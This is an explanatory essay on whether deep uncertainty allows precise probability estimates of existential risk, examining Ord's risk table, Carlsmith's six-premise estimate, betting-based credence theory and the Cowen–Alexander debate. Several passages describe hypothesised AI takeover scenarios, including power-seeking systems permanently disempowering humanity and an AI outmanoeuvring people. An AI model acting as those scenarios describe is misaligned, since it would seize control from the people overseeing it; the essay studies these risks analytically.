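# Whether deep uncertainty supports precise probability estimates for long-range existential risk

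## Deep uncertainty and what a precise estimate means

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters who study such risks often estimate their probability, and politicians have begun to repeat these estimates in speeches. But nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe, and experts share no model of how artificial intelligence (AI), which many in the field regard as the largest threat, would cause one. Defenders and critics of the estimates therefore disagree about how high the probabilities are, what they mean and whether anyone has grounds to state them.

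The dispute centres on a table in *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives his estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (roughly, AI with goals humanity does not share) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human making | 1 in 50 |
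| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Exploding stars | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

Ord explained the total in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. It covers extinction, collapse without recovery and similar losses, and it already allows for the efforts people will make to protect themselves. If humanity went on mostly ignoring the risks, he would say 1 in 3. More than half of the total comes from AI, and that entry is the product of two judgements. Ord gives a 50% chance that someone builds something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity, if so, loses control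 of its future. For the 50% he leans on the typical view among AI researchers. The 20% reflects how hard the people working on the problem seem to find it. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since divided the question into six such steps.)

Ord asks readers not to treat the numbers in his table as completely objective or as precise, since they are meant to show only the right order of magnitude (quoted in Aird's 2020 database of existential risk estimates). His caption adds that each could easily be three times higher or lower. For a figure rounded to the nearest power of ten, being accurate to an order of magnitude and being accurate to a factor of three amount to the same thing. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 is about 1 in 32, a factor of √10, or 3.2, from each. Read this way, "1 in 10" stands for anything from about 3% to about 32%.

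Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he gave numbers because it would have been almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" for a whole book without telling readers whether he meant one in a million or something far larger. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed, but that none of his rounded numbers had moved very far. A podcast page from The Generalist still gives his estimate as roughly one in six.

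### Frequencies, credences and reference classes

In the frequency sense, a probability is how often an outcome occurs over many trials. A die lands on three about once in six throws, and anyone can check this by throwing it repeatedly. The data scientist Steven Stern applied the same standard to Ord's estimate in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* (2023). Stern says we can trust a forecaster who gives a "1 in 6" chance of rain tomorrow if rain follows about one in six of such forecasts. No one can check an estimate of human extinction this way, because extinction can't be repeated.

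Ord's numbers are a different kind of probability, called credences, which are degrees of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a person holds given the available evidence. Under Bayes's theorem, a person should update a credence by multiplying the prior odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. With plenty of evidence, people who start far apart end up close together. In an invented example, two people start at 10% and 1%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 brings them to 99.9% and 99.0%. With a ratio of only 10, they reach 53% and 9%, and their initial disagreement remains. Ord concedes that the evidence on existential risk is too thin to bring everyone to the same estimate.

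Stern suggests that readers treat such credences as a ranking, with AI above climate change and climate change above asteroids, and ignore the particular values. This gives up too much, because Bayes's theorem and expected value calculations (which multiply each outcome's worth by its probability and add the results) both use those values. The ranking would be the same whether the probability for AI were 1 in 10 or 1 in 500, and the dispute is about that difference.

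Estimating a probability from frequencies also takes judgement, because someone has to choose the reference class, the set of past cases to count. Asteroid estimates show how much this choice can matter. Stern compares Ord's estimate of 1 in a million with a calculation by the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti, who put the chance of an extinction-sized asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Much of that gap seems to come from the choice of reference class. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the probability of an asteroid ten kilometres across hitting the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. But astronomers believe they have found all the asteroids of that size near the Earth, and none is on course to hit, so he divides by at least a hundred for the coming century. Dividing by a hundred gives 1 in 150 million, within a factor of two of Salotti's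 estimate. Ord's 1 in a million also includes comets, and the largest comets strike about as often as the largest asteroids and are much harder to track.

Natural hazards as a whole have a longer record, since *Homo sapiens* has survived about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 1 in 500 million, so the natural risk must be far below 1% per century. This argument applies only to dangers that have not grown over time, which excludes AI. The historical record does not settle which reference class to use for AI instead. If the class is new technologies, the frequency of extinction is zero, because none has yet ended humanity. Ord prefers to compare the arrival of smarter machines with the arrival of humans among orangutans and blackbirds, whose fate now depends largely on humans.

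### From Knight's uncertainty to deep uncertainty

Economists were already arguing about cases without a reference class a century ago. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight used "risk" only for chances that can be calculated, either from the symmetry of a die or from statistics on many similar cases. A champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows the usual proportion, and can book the breakage as a fixed cost. A firm that enters an untried line of business has no similar cases to consult, and Knight called its position "uncertainty". He thought the firm's owner still estimates its chances, and then estimates how far to trust that first estimate. By Knight's definitions, the danger from asteroids is a risk, but what is now called "existential risk from AI" is an uncertainty.

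In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and argued that in many cases this relation has no numerical value. He thought some pairs of probabilities could not even be ranked. He also distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the argument for it, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence. New evidence adds weight even when it does not change the probability. In a 1937 article on his *General Theory*, his examples of uncertain knowledge included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years on. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability in these cases: "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had made the calculation.

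Psychologists who study reasoning long focused on what Knight called risk, where the probabilities are known. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) describes experiments in which people drew balls from urns and cards from decks, and researchers measured how far their answers strayed from the correct one. Critics reply that many real uncertainties do not reduce to such tasks.

The term "deep uncertainty" belongs to policy analysis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, define it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

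- the models that relate the forces shaping the future;
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Deep uncertainty can come from disagreement as well as ignorance. Two experts who are each sure of a different model leave a government as deeply uncertain as two who have no model. The item about values matters less for the probability of extinction, although it affects which futures count as a drastic loss of potential. Lempert and colleagues say straight after the definition that factors hard to imagine from today's experience may dominate the long-term future, and this matters more. For existential risk, then, deep uncertainty means that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes.

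AI risk provides an example of each kind of uncertainty. Uncertainty about a parameter doesn't call the model into question. Someone who accepts Ord's two steps but puts the chance of losing control at 4% instead of his 20% gets a risk of 2% instead of 10%. This kind of uncertainty is also the easiest to reduce to a single number. A person who gives equal credence to 4% and 36% (illustrative figures) can average them to get 20%. Ord describes his own practice as taking the average of a broad range.

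Uncertainty about the model concerns whether those are the right steps. Ord's book concentrated on a scenario associated with the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, in which an AI agent built to pursue a goal outmanoeuvres the humans in its way. By 2024 language models had displaced the game-playing agents he had in mind, and Ord said the scenario did not directly apply to them. They were not inherently agents, though he expected people to build agents from them, as developers since have, and they had absorbed an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. His estimate of the risk from AI hardly changed. Perhaps the good and bad news cancelled out, which is close to his own account. A sceptic could answer that the estimate never depended much on the main scenario, since it hardly changed when that scenario was replaced.

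The list of outcomes can also be incomplete. Someone who considers only two futures with advanced AI, one where humans stay in charge and one where they die out, omits a third that Ord takes seriously, in which an AI runs the future for its own ends but keeps people alive because they interest it. An outcome can be given a probability once someone has identified it. For all unforeseen risks together, Ord estimated 1 in 30, and his only argument was that people fifty or a hundred years ago would have done badly at predicting today's main dangers. When asked why the figure was not higher, he admitted that he had less to say.

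### Four meanings of "precise"

Critics call figures like Ord's falsely precise, and Ord himself asks readers not to take them as precise. "Precise" can mean at least four things here. An estimate may be stated as a single number rather than a range. It may be resilient, so that new evidence would change it little. It may come from a method that is accurate over many cases, so that about one in ten events assigned a 10% probability happen. Or informed people may agree on it.

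The first property guarantees little, as an example with two coins shows. Someone has tossed the first coin 10,000 times and counted 5,000 heads. The second coin is bent, and nobody has tossed it or knows which side the bend favours. A sensible person would give a 50% probability of heads on the next toss of either coin. For the bent coin, this estimate follows from the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another.

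Suppose each coin now lands heads ten times in a row. If every possible bias of the bent coin was equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of heads after *h* heads in *n* tosses as (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the bent coin, this probability rises from 1/2 to 11/12, or 92%. By the same formula, the well-tested coin goes from 50% to 50.05%. Even before the first of these tosses, a run of ten heads had a probability of about 1 in 1,000 for the tested coin and 1 in 11 for the bent one. So two credences can agree on the next toss while the beliefs behind them differ enormously. A bare "50%" does not show this difference, which Keynes called weight.

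An estimate can also be accurate over many cases and still change easily with new evidence. If a box holds thousands of bent coins, with biases spread evenly over the whole range, a person who says 50% for the first toss of each coin will be right about the overall proportion of heads. Yet tossing any coin once would shift the estimate for that coin. People can also agree on an estimate without knowing much. Two strangers who look at one bent coin will probably both say 50%, because neither knows which way it is biased.

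Ord's 10% for AI is precise in the first sense but, by his own account, not resilient. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the big numbers for big uncertain risks "could change the most with the smallest amount of additional evidence". Nobody can score his estimate for accuracy against a run of similar events, and even survival to the end of the century would be little evidence either way. An estimate of 1 in 10 implies a 90% chance of survival and an estimate of 1 in 1,000 implies 99.9%, so survival would favour the second over the first by a ratio of only 1.1. Estimates also differ widely between people. The AI estimates that Aird had collected by May 2020 run from 0.05% to 50%, a thousandfold spread, and participants in a later forecasting tournament stayed far apart too. Some of the spread in Aird's collection comes from differences in the event or the period. But he also warns that many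 of the estimators had read or talked to one another, which makes any agreement between them weaker evidence than it looks. One of them, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, called his own numbers "very made up" and said that he would give different ones if asked again.

None of this refutes Ord, who claimed to give only the order of magnitude, but the thousandfold spread means that even the order of magnitude is in dispute. Deep uncertainty raises three questions about such an estimate: whether ignorance shifts it in a known direction, whether it leaves a number worth stating, and whether anyone needs that number in order to act.

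There are four competing positions on these questions. Some hold that a rational person should always be willing to give a single probability, however thin the evidence, because every decision implies one. Longtermists, who regard improving the long-run future as a key moral priority, argue that the stakes remain high even when the risk is uncertain, because so many future lives may depend on the outcome. A third group holds that the estimates are too poorly supported for governments to base policy on them. A fourth would replace the single number with a range of probabilities, or report a separate measure of ignorance.

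## The case for always giving a single probability

Defenders of single probabilities point out that everyone has to act. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is treating catastrophe as too unlikely to be worth the money, even if no minister has estimated the probability. Refusing to state a probability leaves that judgement in place and makes it harder for others to check.

### Bets and coherence

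Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently turned this thought into a theory of probability in the late 1920s. The philosopher Donald Gillies sets out both versions in *The subjective theory*. Ramsey could not see the logical relations between evidence and conclusion that Keynes believed in, and he suspected that nobody else could either. He proposed measuring a belief by how far a person is willing to act on it. "All our lives we are in a sense betting," he wrote, since anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run.

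*The Next Swan*, an essay on Ramsey, retells Ramsey's example of a traveller at a crossroads. The traveller thinks he knows the right road but could make a detour to ask someone, and the surer he is, the shorter the detour he will accept. Suppose the wrong road would add an hour to his journey, and the longest detour he would accept is fifteen minutes (both figures are invented). Asking saves him an hour if he is wrong and nothing if he is right, so he must put the chance of being wrong at 15/60, or 25%.

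We learn much less from a single observed choice, which implies only a limit on the odds. If we know only that he turned down a twenty-minute detour, we can infer only that he puts the chance of being wrong below a third. Similarly, a government that won't pay £1 billion to prevent a £100 billion loss (again, invented figures) acts as if the loss has a probability below 1%, but its refusal would be equally consistent with 0.5% or 0.0001%.

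Gillies describes a stricter measurement. Mr B names a price *q* for a bet on some event, as a fraction of the stake. Ms A then chooses the stake *S*. B pays her *qS* and receives *S* if the event happens. She may make the stake negative, which makes B the seller of the bet instead of the buyer. B doesn't know which he will be, so his safest choice is to name the price he thinks fair.

His prices must also be consistent with each other. Suppose he prices a bet on catastrophe at 10% of its payout and a bet on no catastrophe at 80%. If Ms A makes him sell her both bets, each paying £100 if it wins, he collects £90 and pays out £100 whatever happens, so he is certain to lose £10. Ramsey and de Finetti proved that a set of prices is safe from this kind of sure loss, or "coherent", if and only if the prices obey the axioms of probability.

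This proof does not require the event to be repeatable. *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2014) explains that de Finetti doubted "repeatable event" even had a clear meaning, because we never know all the conditions of an experiment. He justified the use of probabilities by coherence, which applies to human extinction as much as to a coin toss. The theory also does not require anyone to feel like a gambler. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey dropped his earlier psychological interpretation of subjective probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

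But coherence allows many different estimates. Someone can coherently give catastrophe 10% and survival 90%, or give them 0.001% and 99.999%. Gillies stresses that, on the subjective theory, two perfectly reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different degrees of belief. The betting argument therefore supports having a single probability but does not support any particular one, including Ord's.

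Bets are also a poor way to measure this belief, since nobody can collect winnings after extinction. The obvious fix is to pay the pessimist £100 now and have them repay more if humanity survives. Leaving interest aside, someone who puts extinction at 10% should agree to repay up to £111, and someone who puts it at 1%, up to £101. Over fifty years, a disagreement of 0.2 percentage points about the annual interest rate would change the repayment by about as much.

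Some critics reject the step from bets to beliefs altogether. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay against precise credences, separates the weight a person gives to a possibility from the odds that person would accept, because accepting odds is already a decision. A traveller who has no idea which road is right must still take one. Share dealers, as Gillies notes, quote one price for buying and another for selling, and a person might do the same with bets on catastrophe. (The philosopher Adam Elga later devised a pair of bets to argue that anyone who does this can end up refusing a sure profit.)

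The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) writes in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that decision theory offers strong arguments that rationality requires modelling uncertainty with probabilities. He applies this to the possibility that there are objective moral truths and that any sufficiently intelligent AI would discover them and act on them. If so, the standard argument for AI risk fails. Häggström is sceptical about this possibility, but he says we should give it a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the risk from AI stays above zero.

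He knows this result is modest. In a footnote, he says that "nonzero" tends to suggest "very small", but he means something larger, and puts existential risk from AI over the next hundred years close to Ord's 10%. His general argument about rationality supports only a probability above zero, and he relies on a separate book for the higher estimate. He also admits that it is unclear how to put a probability on a claim about the nature of morality. Itzhak Gilboa, one of the two authors he cites on rationality, helped develop a leading theory of how to make decisions using a set of probabilities instead of one.

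### One-off events and vague words

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a more practical argument in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), that giving a number is simpler than describing a probability in words. Suppose a team of experts concludes that people are "very unlikely" to land on Mars by 2050. The same phrase describes a landing on Pluto by then, and even a visit to the Andromeda galaxy, which would need new physics. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 25%, and a space agency might plan differently for each. "Possible" is even vaguer, because it covers everything from one in a billion upwards.

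Alexander also argues that probability estimates for one-time events can be good or bad. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, answers questions for clients, such as whether Joe Biden would be impeached. When they say 17%, their estimate moves in the right direction with the news, and about 17% of the events they put at 17% happen. An oil company that acted on their estimates would do better than one that picked numbers at random. Alexander tells anyone who still refuses to call such an estimate a probability to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way. His own estimate that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

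The oil company has good reason to trust Samotsvety because of the team's record on questions that have since been answered. That reason does not apply to a question about extinction, and Alexander concedes that people hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about impeachment. He still thinks a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion. If you knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world, he says, you should answer 50%. Most people find that absurd, which he takes as proof that they know quite a lot, for example that most technologies do not destroy the world. They also know that AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, so they can't get a probability just by counting how many technologies have destroyed the world.

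The podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* reasonably objects to the 50%, because with no knowledge at all, the answer depends on how many outcomes a person lists. Someone who lists extinction, lasting damage and neither would give each a third. But Alexander's case requires only that people know something relevant, and that a number reports their resulting judgment more clearly than "a little likely, but not super likely" does.

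### Carlsmith's six premises

The fullest attempt to build such a number for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates how likely it is that humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. He considers systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that accurately model what power over people would achieve. He divides the route to catastrophe into six premises, gives each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six probabilities.

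| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
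| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. In a May 2022 note he raised it to more than 10%, giving only the new total. Small changes to the premises' probabilities can produce a revision of that size. Raising 65% to 74%, 80% to 91% and 40% to 46% wherever they appear, while leaving the last premise unchanged, increases the product from 5.1% to 10.0%. Few people could say confidently whether their credence in one of these premises was 40% or 46%.

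This layout lets a critic find exactly where he disagrees. Carlsmith gives only 40% to the third premise because a system only has to be safe on the inputs it will actually meet, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many failures before anyone deploys it. A reader who trusts testing more, and says 10%, gets a total of 1.3%. The two can then argue about testing. If Carlsmith had written only that the risk was "significant", they might never have discovered what they disagreed about.

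Carlsmith warns that his total may depend on how many premises he chose. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, so each added premise tends to lower the product. If someone never goes above 90%, even for steps that seem obvious, three such steps give 73%, six give 53% and twelve give 28%. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his six-premise argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he was trying to be consistent and was already used to the six-premise version, so he doubts that the exercise did much to remove the bias. Using fewer premises has its own risk, because a short argument can hide several steps that all have to hold.

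Other errors would make the product too low. When estimating a later premise, it is hard to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true. A world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage is probably one whose institutions are coping badly, and a person who forgets this will give the fifth premise too low a probability. Catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for instance if someone deploys a dangerous system that did not look attractive. Carlsmith therefore calls his product a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

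His estimate is also unstable. It comes to about 1% when he uses low values for all the premises and about 40% when he uses high ones. His central estimate varies between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he has been thinking about. He suspects that such detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong, and he notes that the friends and colleagues he discusses AI with already worry about it. He says he tried to allow for these last two doubts "hazily" in the probabilities.

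### How several models become one number

Carlsmith's 5% comes from one argument. A person who takes several arguments seriously can still arrive at a single probability, by averaging what each model implies and weighting each by the credence that it is the right one:

P(catastrophe) = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃

Here is an example with three invented models.

| Model | Weight | Probability of catastrophe | Contribution to the average |
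|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.06 points |
| B | 0.3 | 5% | 1.5 points |
| C | 0.1 | 40% | 4 points |
| Average | | | 5.6% |

The average is 5.6%, and 72% of it comes from model C, which the person thinks is probably wrong. The weighted median is only 0.1%. Moving 0.08 of weight from C to A would lower the average to 2.4%. A modest piece of evidence, such as an observation five times less likely under C than under A or B, would lower it from 5.6% to 2.6%.

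Alexander accepts that people have to use informal reasoning to decide how much weight to give each model. That is reasonable, but it makes the total depend mainly on the input that is hardest to defend. Nobody has a method for telling whether an unlikely model of the future deserves a weight of 0.1 or 0.02. The weights also add up to 1, which leaves none for a model that nobody has thought of.

A defender of precise credences can accept all of this. The 5.6% follows from the person's current beliefs, and the calculation shows that the credence in model C is the first one to examine. Someone who refused to average would still hold those beliefs and have to act on them. But like the 50% for the bent coin, the 5.6% is not resilient.

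### False precision

Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between the outcomes, not how much the speaker knows, which is why the tested coin and the bent coin can both get 50%. Many people read a figure such as 5.6% as a claim to know more than anyone could, and Alexander agrees that a person who put the chance of a Mars landing at exactly 45.11782% would sound like a loon. But anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number can ask the person who gave it.

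According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti rejected the idea that subjective probabilities are guesses about objective ones. If he was right, an estimate of 10% is not a measurement of some true risk, so it can't be faulted as too exact a measurement. He regarded exact degrees of belief as a fiction that lets people use mathematics and does no harm as long as they remember that approximate premises give approximate conclusions.

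Saying that "10%" claims no accuracy is a good reply to the charge of false precision, but Alexander can't consistently use that defence and also appeal to Samotsvety's record. When he says that the best forecasters' last digit is informative, so that events they put at 23% happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%, he is claiming accuracy, and he has results to support it. Nobody has such results for existential catastrophe. If "10%" claims no accuracy there, the listener learns what the speaker believes but gets no reason to believe it too.

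Alexander replies that when the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, we should treat it like the news that climatologists believe in global warming, as a sign that a well-informed person has found some arguments convincing. This is fair, but it makes the number only as good as the arguments, which the listener still has to read. A reader also can't question a table of estimates, or a politician who quotes one figure from it. Carlsmith's practice is better, because he prints the spread from 1% to 40% alongside his 5% and explains what moves it.

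### Why the two sides hear the same number differently

Another trap is that people can mean different things when they state a probability. The AI researcher Richard Ngo noticed this during a frustrating debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and describes it in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Some people report what their model of the world implies, without allowing for flaws in the model that they can't identify, which Ngo calls following "inside view norms". Others make that allowance before they speak, which he calls following "Knightian norms". Someone following Knightian norms might be unable to imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate, and still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because imagination is a poor guide to the subject.

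Ngo prefers Knightian norms for questions about the far future because the question itself may be faulty. Someone who was asked in 1823 which science would be advancing fastest in 2023 could have considered every science he knew or could imagine without thinking of computer science. Similarly, someone who asks whether humans will be extinct in a thousand years may not have considered a future in which all humans are digital.

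Suppose someone says "My credence in AI x-risk is 90%", meaning that she sees very few ways for humanity to survive. Her listener assumes that she has already allowed for flaws in her reasoning that she can't see. He takes 90% to mean that she thinks there is at most a 10% chance that her whole picture of the future is mistaken in some way that would save us, and he replies that nobody can forecast that well. They spend the rest of the conversation on whether such forecasts are possible and never discuss her reasons. Ngo advises her to describe her model ("I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive"), or to say that the 90% is her inside view and that most people would adjust it.

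Probabilities are harder to compare when some include an allowance for doubts about the underlying argument and others don't, which weakens one of the main arguments for stating them. Carlsmith's 5% already includes some allowance for his doubts about this kind of argument, so it answers a different question from someone else's unadjusted 90%.

The adjustment is also complicated. Ngo would judge its size from the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how many successful predictions its author has made. He would ideally report three figures: the credence that a claim is true, the credence that it is false, and the share left to Knightian uncertainty. In practice, he says, people add the Knightian share to "false" when they think the claim bears the burden of proof. Suppose the speaker who gave 90% sets aside half of her credence as Knightian (an invented figure), leaving 45% for catastrophe,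 5% for survival and 50% unassigned. She reports a 45% chance of catastrophe if she thinks the pessimists have to prove their case, and 95% if she thinks the optimists do. Ngo calls this habit unprincipled, and it is part of why he advises people not to report credences on such questions at all.

He thinks the dispute over Knightian uncertainty often makes little difference to what people should do, because the best plan is usually the one their actual models support. One commenter on his post agreed that the misunderstanding was worth avoiding but suspected that it was only part of the problem. The two sides often disagree about how much allowance for unknown flaws is justified, and they would still disagree after the speaker rephrased her 90%.

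## The longtermist argument that uncertainty leaves the stakes high

Longtermists usually accept that nobody can forecast the far future well. They deny that this makes existential risk less important, because even a small credence matters when the stakes are large enough. In March 2023, two bloggers discussed the simpler question of whether ignorance about AI is by itself a reason to worry less.

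### Cowen, Alexander and the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy"

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argues that nobody can predict the long-run effects of a radical new technology. People who saw the first printing presses had little idea what would follow, which included both the industrial revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen expects AI to bring change on this scale. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He says extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other imaginable future, so he isn't impressed by the fact that extinction is possible.

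Cowen also thinks that arguing about the future makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to destroy than to create, and easier to describe the end of the world than to describe how a complicated society would hold together. On his view, people who reason about AI for long enough will come to expect disaster whether or not the danger is real. If he is right, that is a reason to lower their estimates, but he doesn't say by how much.

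Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accusing Cowen of reasoning that we have no idea what will happen and "Therefore, it'll be fine." Alexander could not find a strong version of this argument, so he tried three possible readings.

Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely wipe out humanity, and that we should stay close to this low base rate unless we have a strong reason to leave it. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We wouldn't conclude that the ship was harmless just because we couldn't say what would happen. There is no base rate for alien starships, and he thinks there is none for AI that surpasses humans either. A critic can count a hundred major inventions that didn't kill everyone, but Alexander can count about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species arose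 from an earlier one and, he says, wiped it out. He thinks Cowen has given no argument for preferring either count.

Cowen may instead mean that extinction is one of a hundred possibilities, so it has a 1% chance. The aliens might also be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium. By this reasoning, thinking of another hundred stories could lower the chance of extinction to 0.5%. Alexander objects that this treats all the stories as equally detailed and equally likely.

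The last reading is that we should assume a danger is absent until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this to doctors saying early in 2020 that there was "no evidence" that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence against it either.

Alexander also appeals to his rule that total ignorance about a claim means giving it 50%. He says anyone who gives a different number can't be relying on uncertainty alone and has to present a specific case. His own estimate for extinction from AI was 33% at this point (20% in his 2024 essay), and he complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1% or 33%.

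The 50% rule has the same defect as counting alien stories, since the answer depends on how a person lists the outcomes. But Alexander doesn't need the rule to answer Cowen. He only has to show that ignorance doesn't make the probability low, and the starship example shows this.

Cowen is right that each specific scenario is unlikely, but extinction covers many specific scenarios. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 200 possible futures, each with a probability of 0.5%. If two of them end in extinction, the risk is 1%, and if sixty do, it is 30%. Radical agnosticism gives no way to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

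Cowen also has a better argument, which Alexander does not address. He imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending. In his view, we will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, so we might as well have the benefits. If all the options are equally uncertain, their uncertainty is no reason to choose one over another, so this argument doesn't commit the fallacy that Alexander describes.

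However, Cowen does predict other effects of AI, even though he says nobody is good at predicting the results of a radical technology. He expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, and he thinks AI could extend American leadership and help with other existential risks. If he can weigh these predictions in favour of going ahead, other people can weigh extinction against it. He doesn't dismiss the danger completely, since he supports work on AI safety and has funded some of it.

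In May he argued on a podcast, announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), that people who fear extinction from AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power to reduce a risk that is far from certain. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, had already proposed a more modest goal in a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) reprinted in April. Ngo agreed that safety researchers had not tried hard enough to set out their arguments in formal papers, but he wanted only to establish, as a credible scientific hypothesis, that advanced AI might seek power against human wishes. He thought most people who found this credible would agree that investigating it should be a priority.

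### Why one credible model might be enough

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell generalizes a similar idea in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025). He observes that an argument that extinction is very unlikely may be flawed, and that the chance of a flaw may be much larger than the estimated probability of extinction. He concludes that people should consider every credible model of the future, including those they think are probably wrong, before deciding that little is at stake.

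The calculation weights each model by its credence, but what it averages is how much a project would be worth if that model were true. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a model on which a project is worth 1 unit, and gives 1% to a model on which it is worth a million (invented figures):

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.99

Nearly all of this total comes from the model she thinks is wrong. If new evidence made her 99.5% confident in the modest model, the total would still be about 5,000. She would have to cut her credence in the other model to one in a million to reduce its contribution to 1 unit. Chappell concludes that it "hardly matters at all how many credible models entail low stakes".

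Unlikely models can affect the expected value of the future much more than they can affect an average probability of catastrophe. A model with a weight of 1% can add at most one percentage point to that probability, because no probability exceeds 100%. The value of the future has no obvious maximum, so a model with the same weight can add almost any amount to the expected value.

Chappell allows one exception, that a model with equally vast stakes in the opposite direction could cancel the first. When a commenter asked whether his claim was literally true, he explained that a 1% chance of vast stakes counts as a high expected stake by itself, but that other possibilities might outweigh it. These possibilities need not have the same probability or size as the first. In the example above, a 0.5% chance that the same project causes a loss of 2 million would cancel the 1% chance of gaining a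 million. So working out the total requires looking for ways the project could do enormous harm, even when one model is promising. Chappell thinks many projects have a chance of doing vast good without a comparable risk of vast harm.

### The time of perils

One of Chappell's targets is a 2022 paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad argued that people who think existential risk is high may have less reason to regard reducing it as overwhelmingly important. A simple calculation shows how this counterintuitive claim can be true. It treats every century of survival as equally valuable and compares three invented assumptions about the risk.

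| Risk of extinction | Expected further centuries | Expected further centuries if we remove this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in every century | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1% in every century | 99 | 100 | 1 |
| 20% this century, then 0.001% in each later century | 80,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

If the risk is constant, removing it for this century gains exactly one century, however high the risk is. At 20% per century, someone who prevents a catastrophe now has probably only postponed it. The gain is enormous only if the risk is temporary, as in the last row. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if humanity survives the next few centuries.

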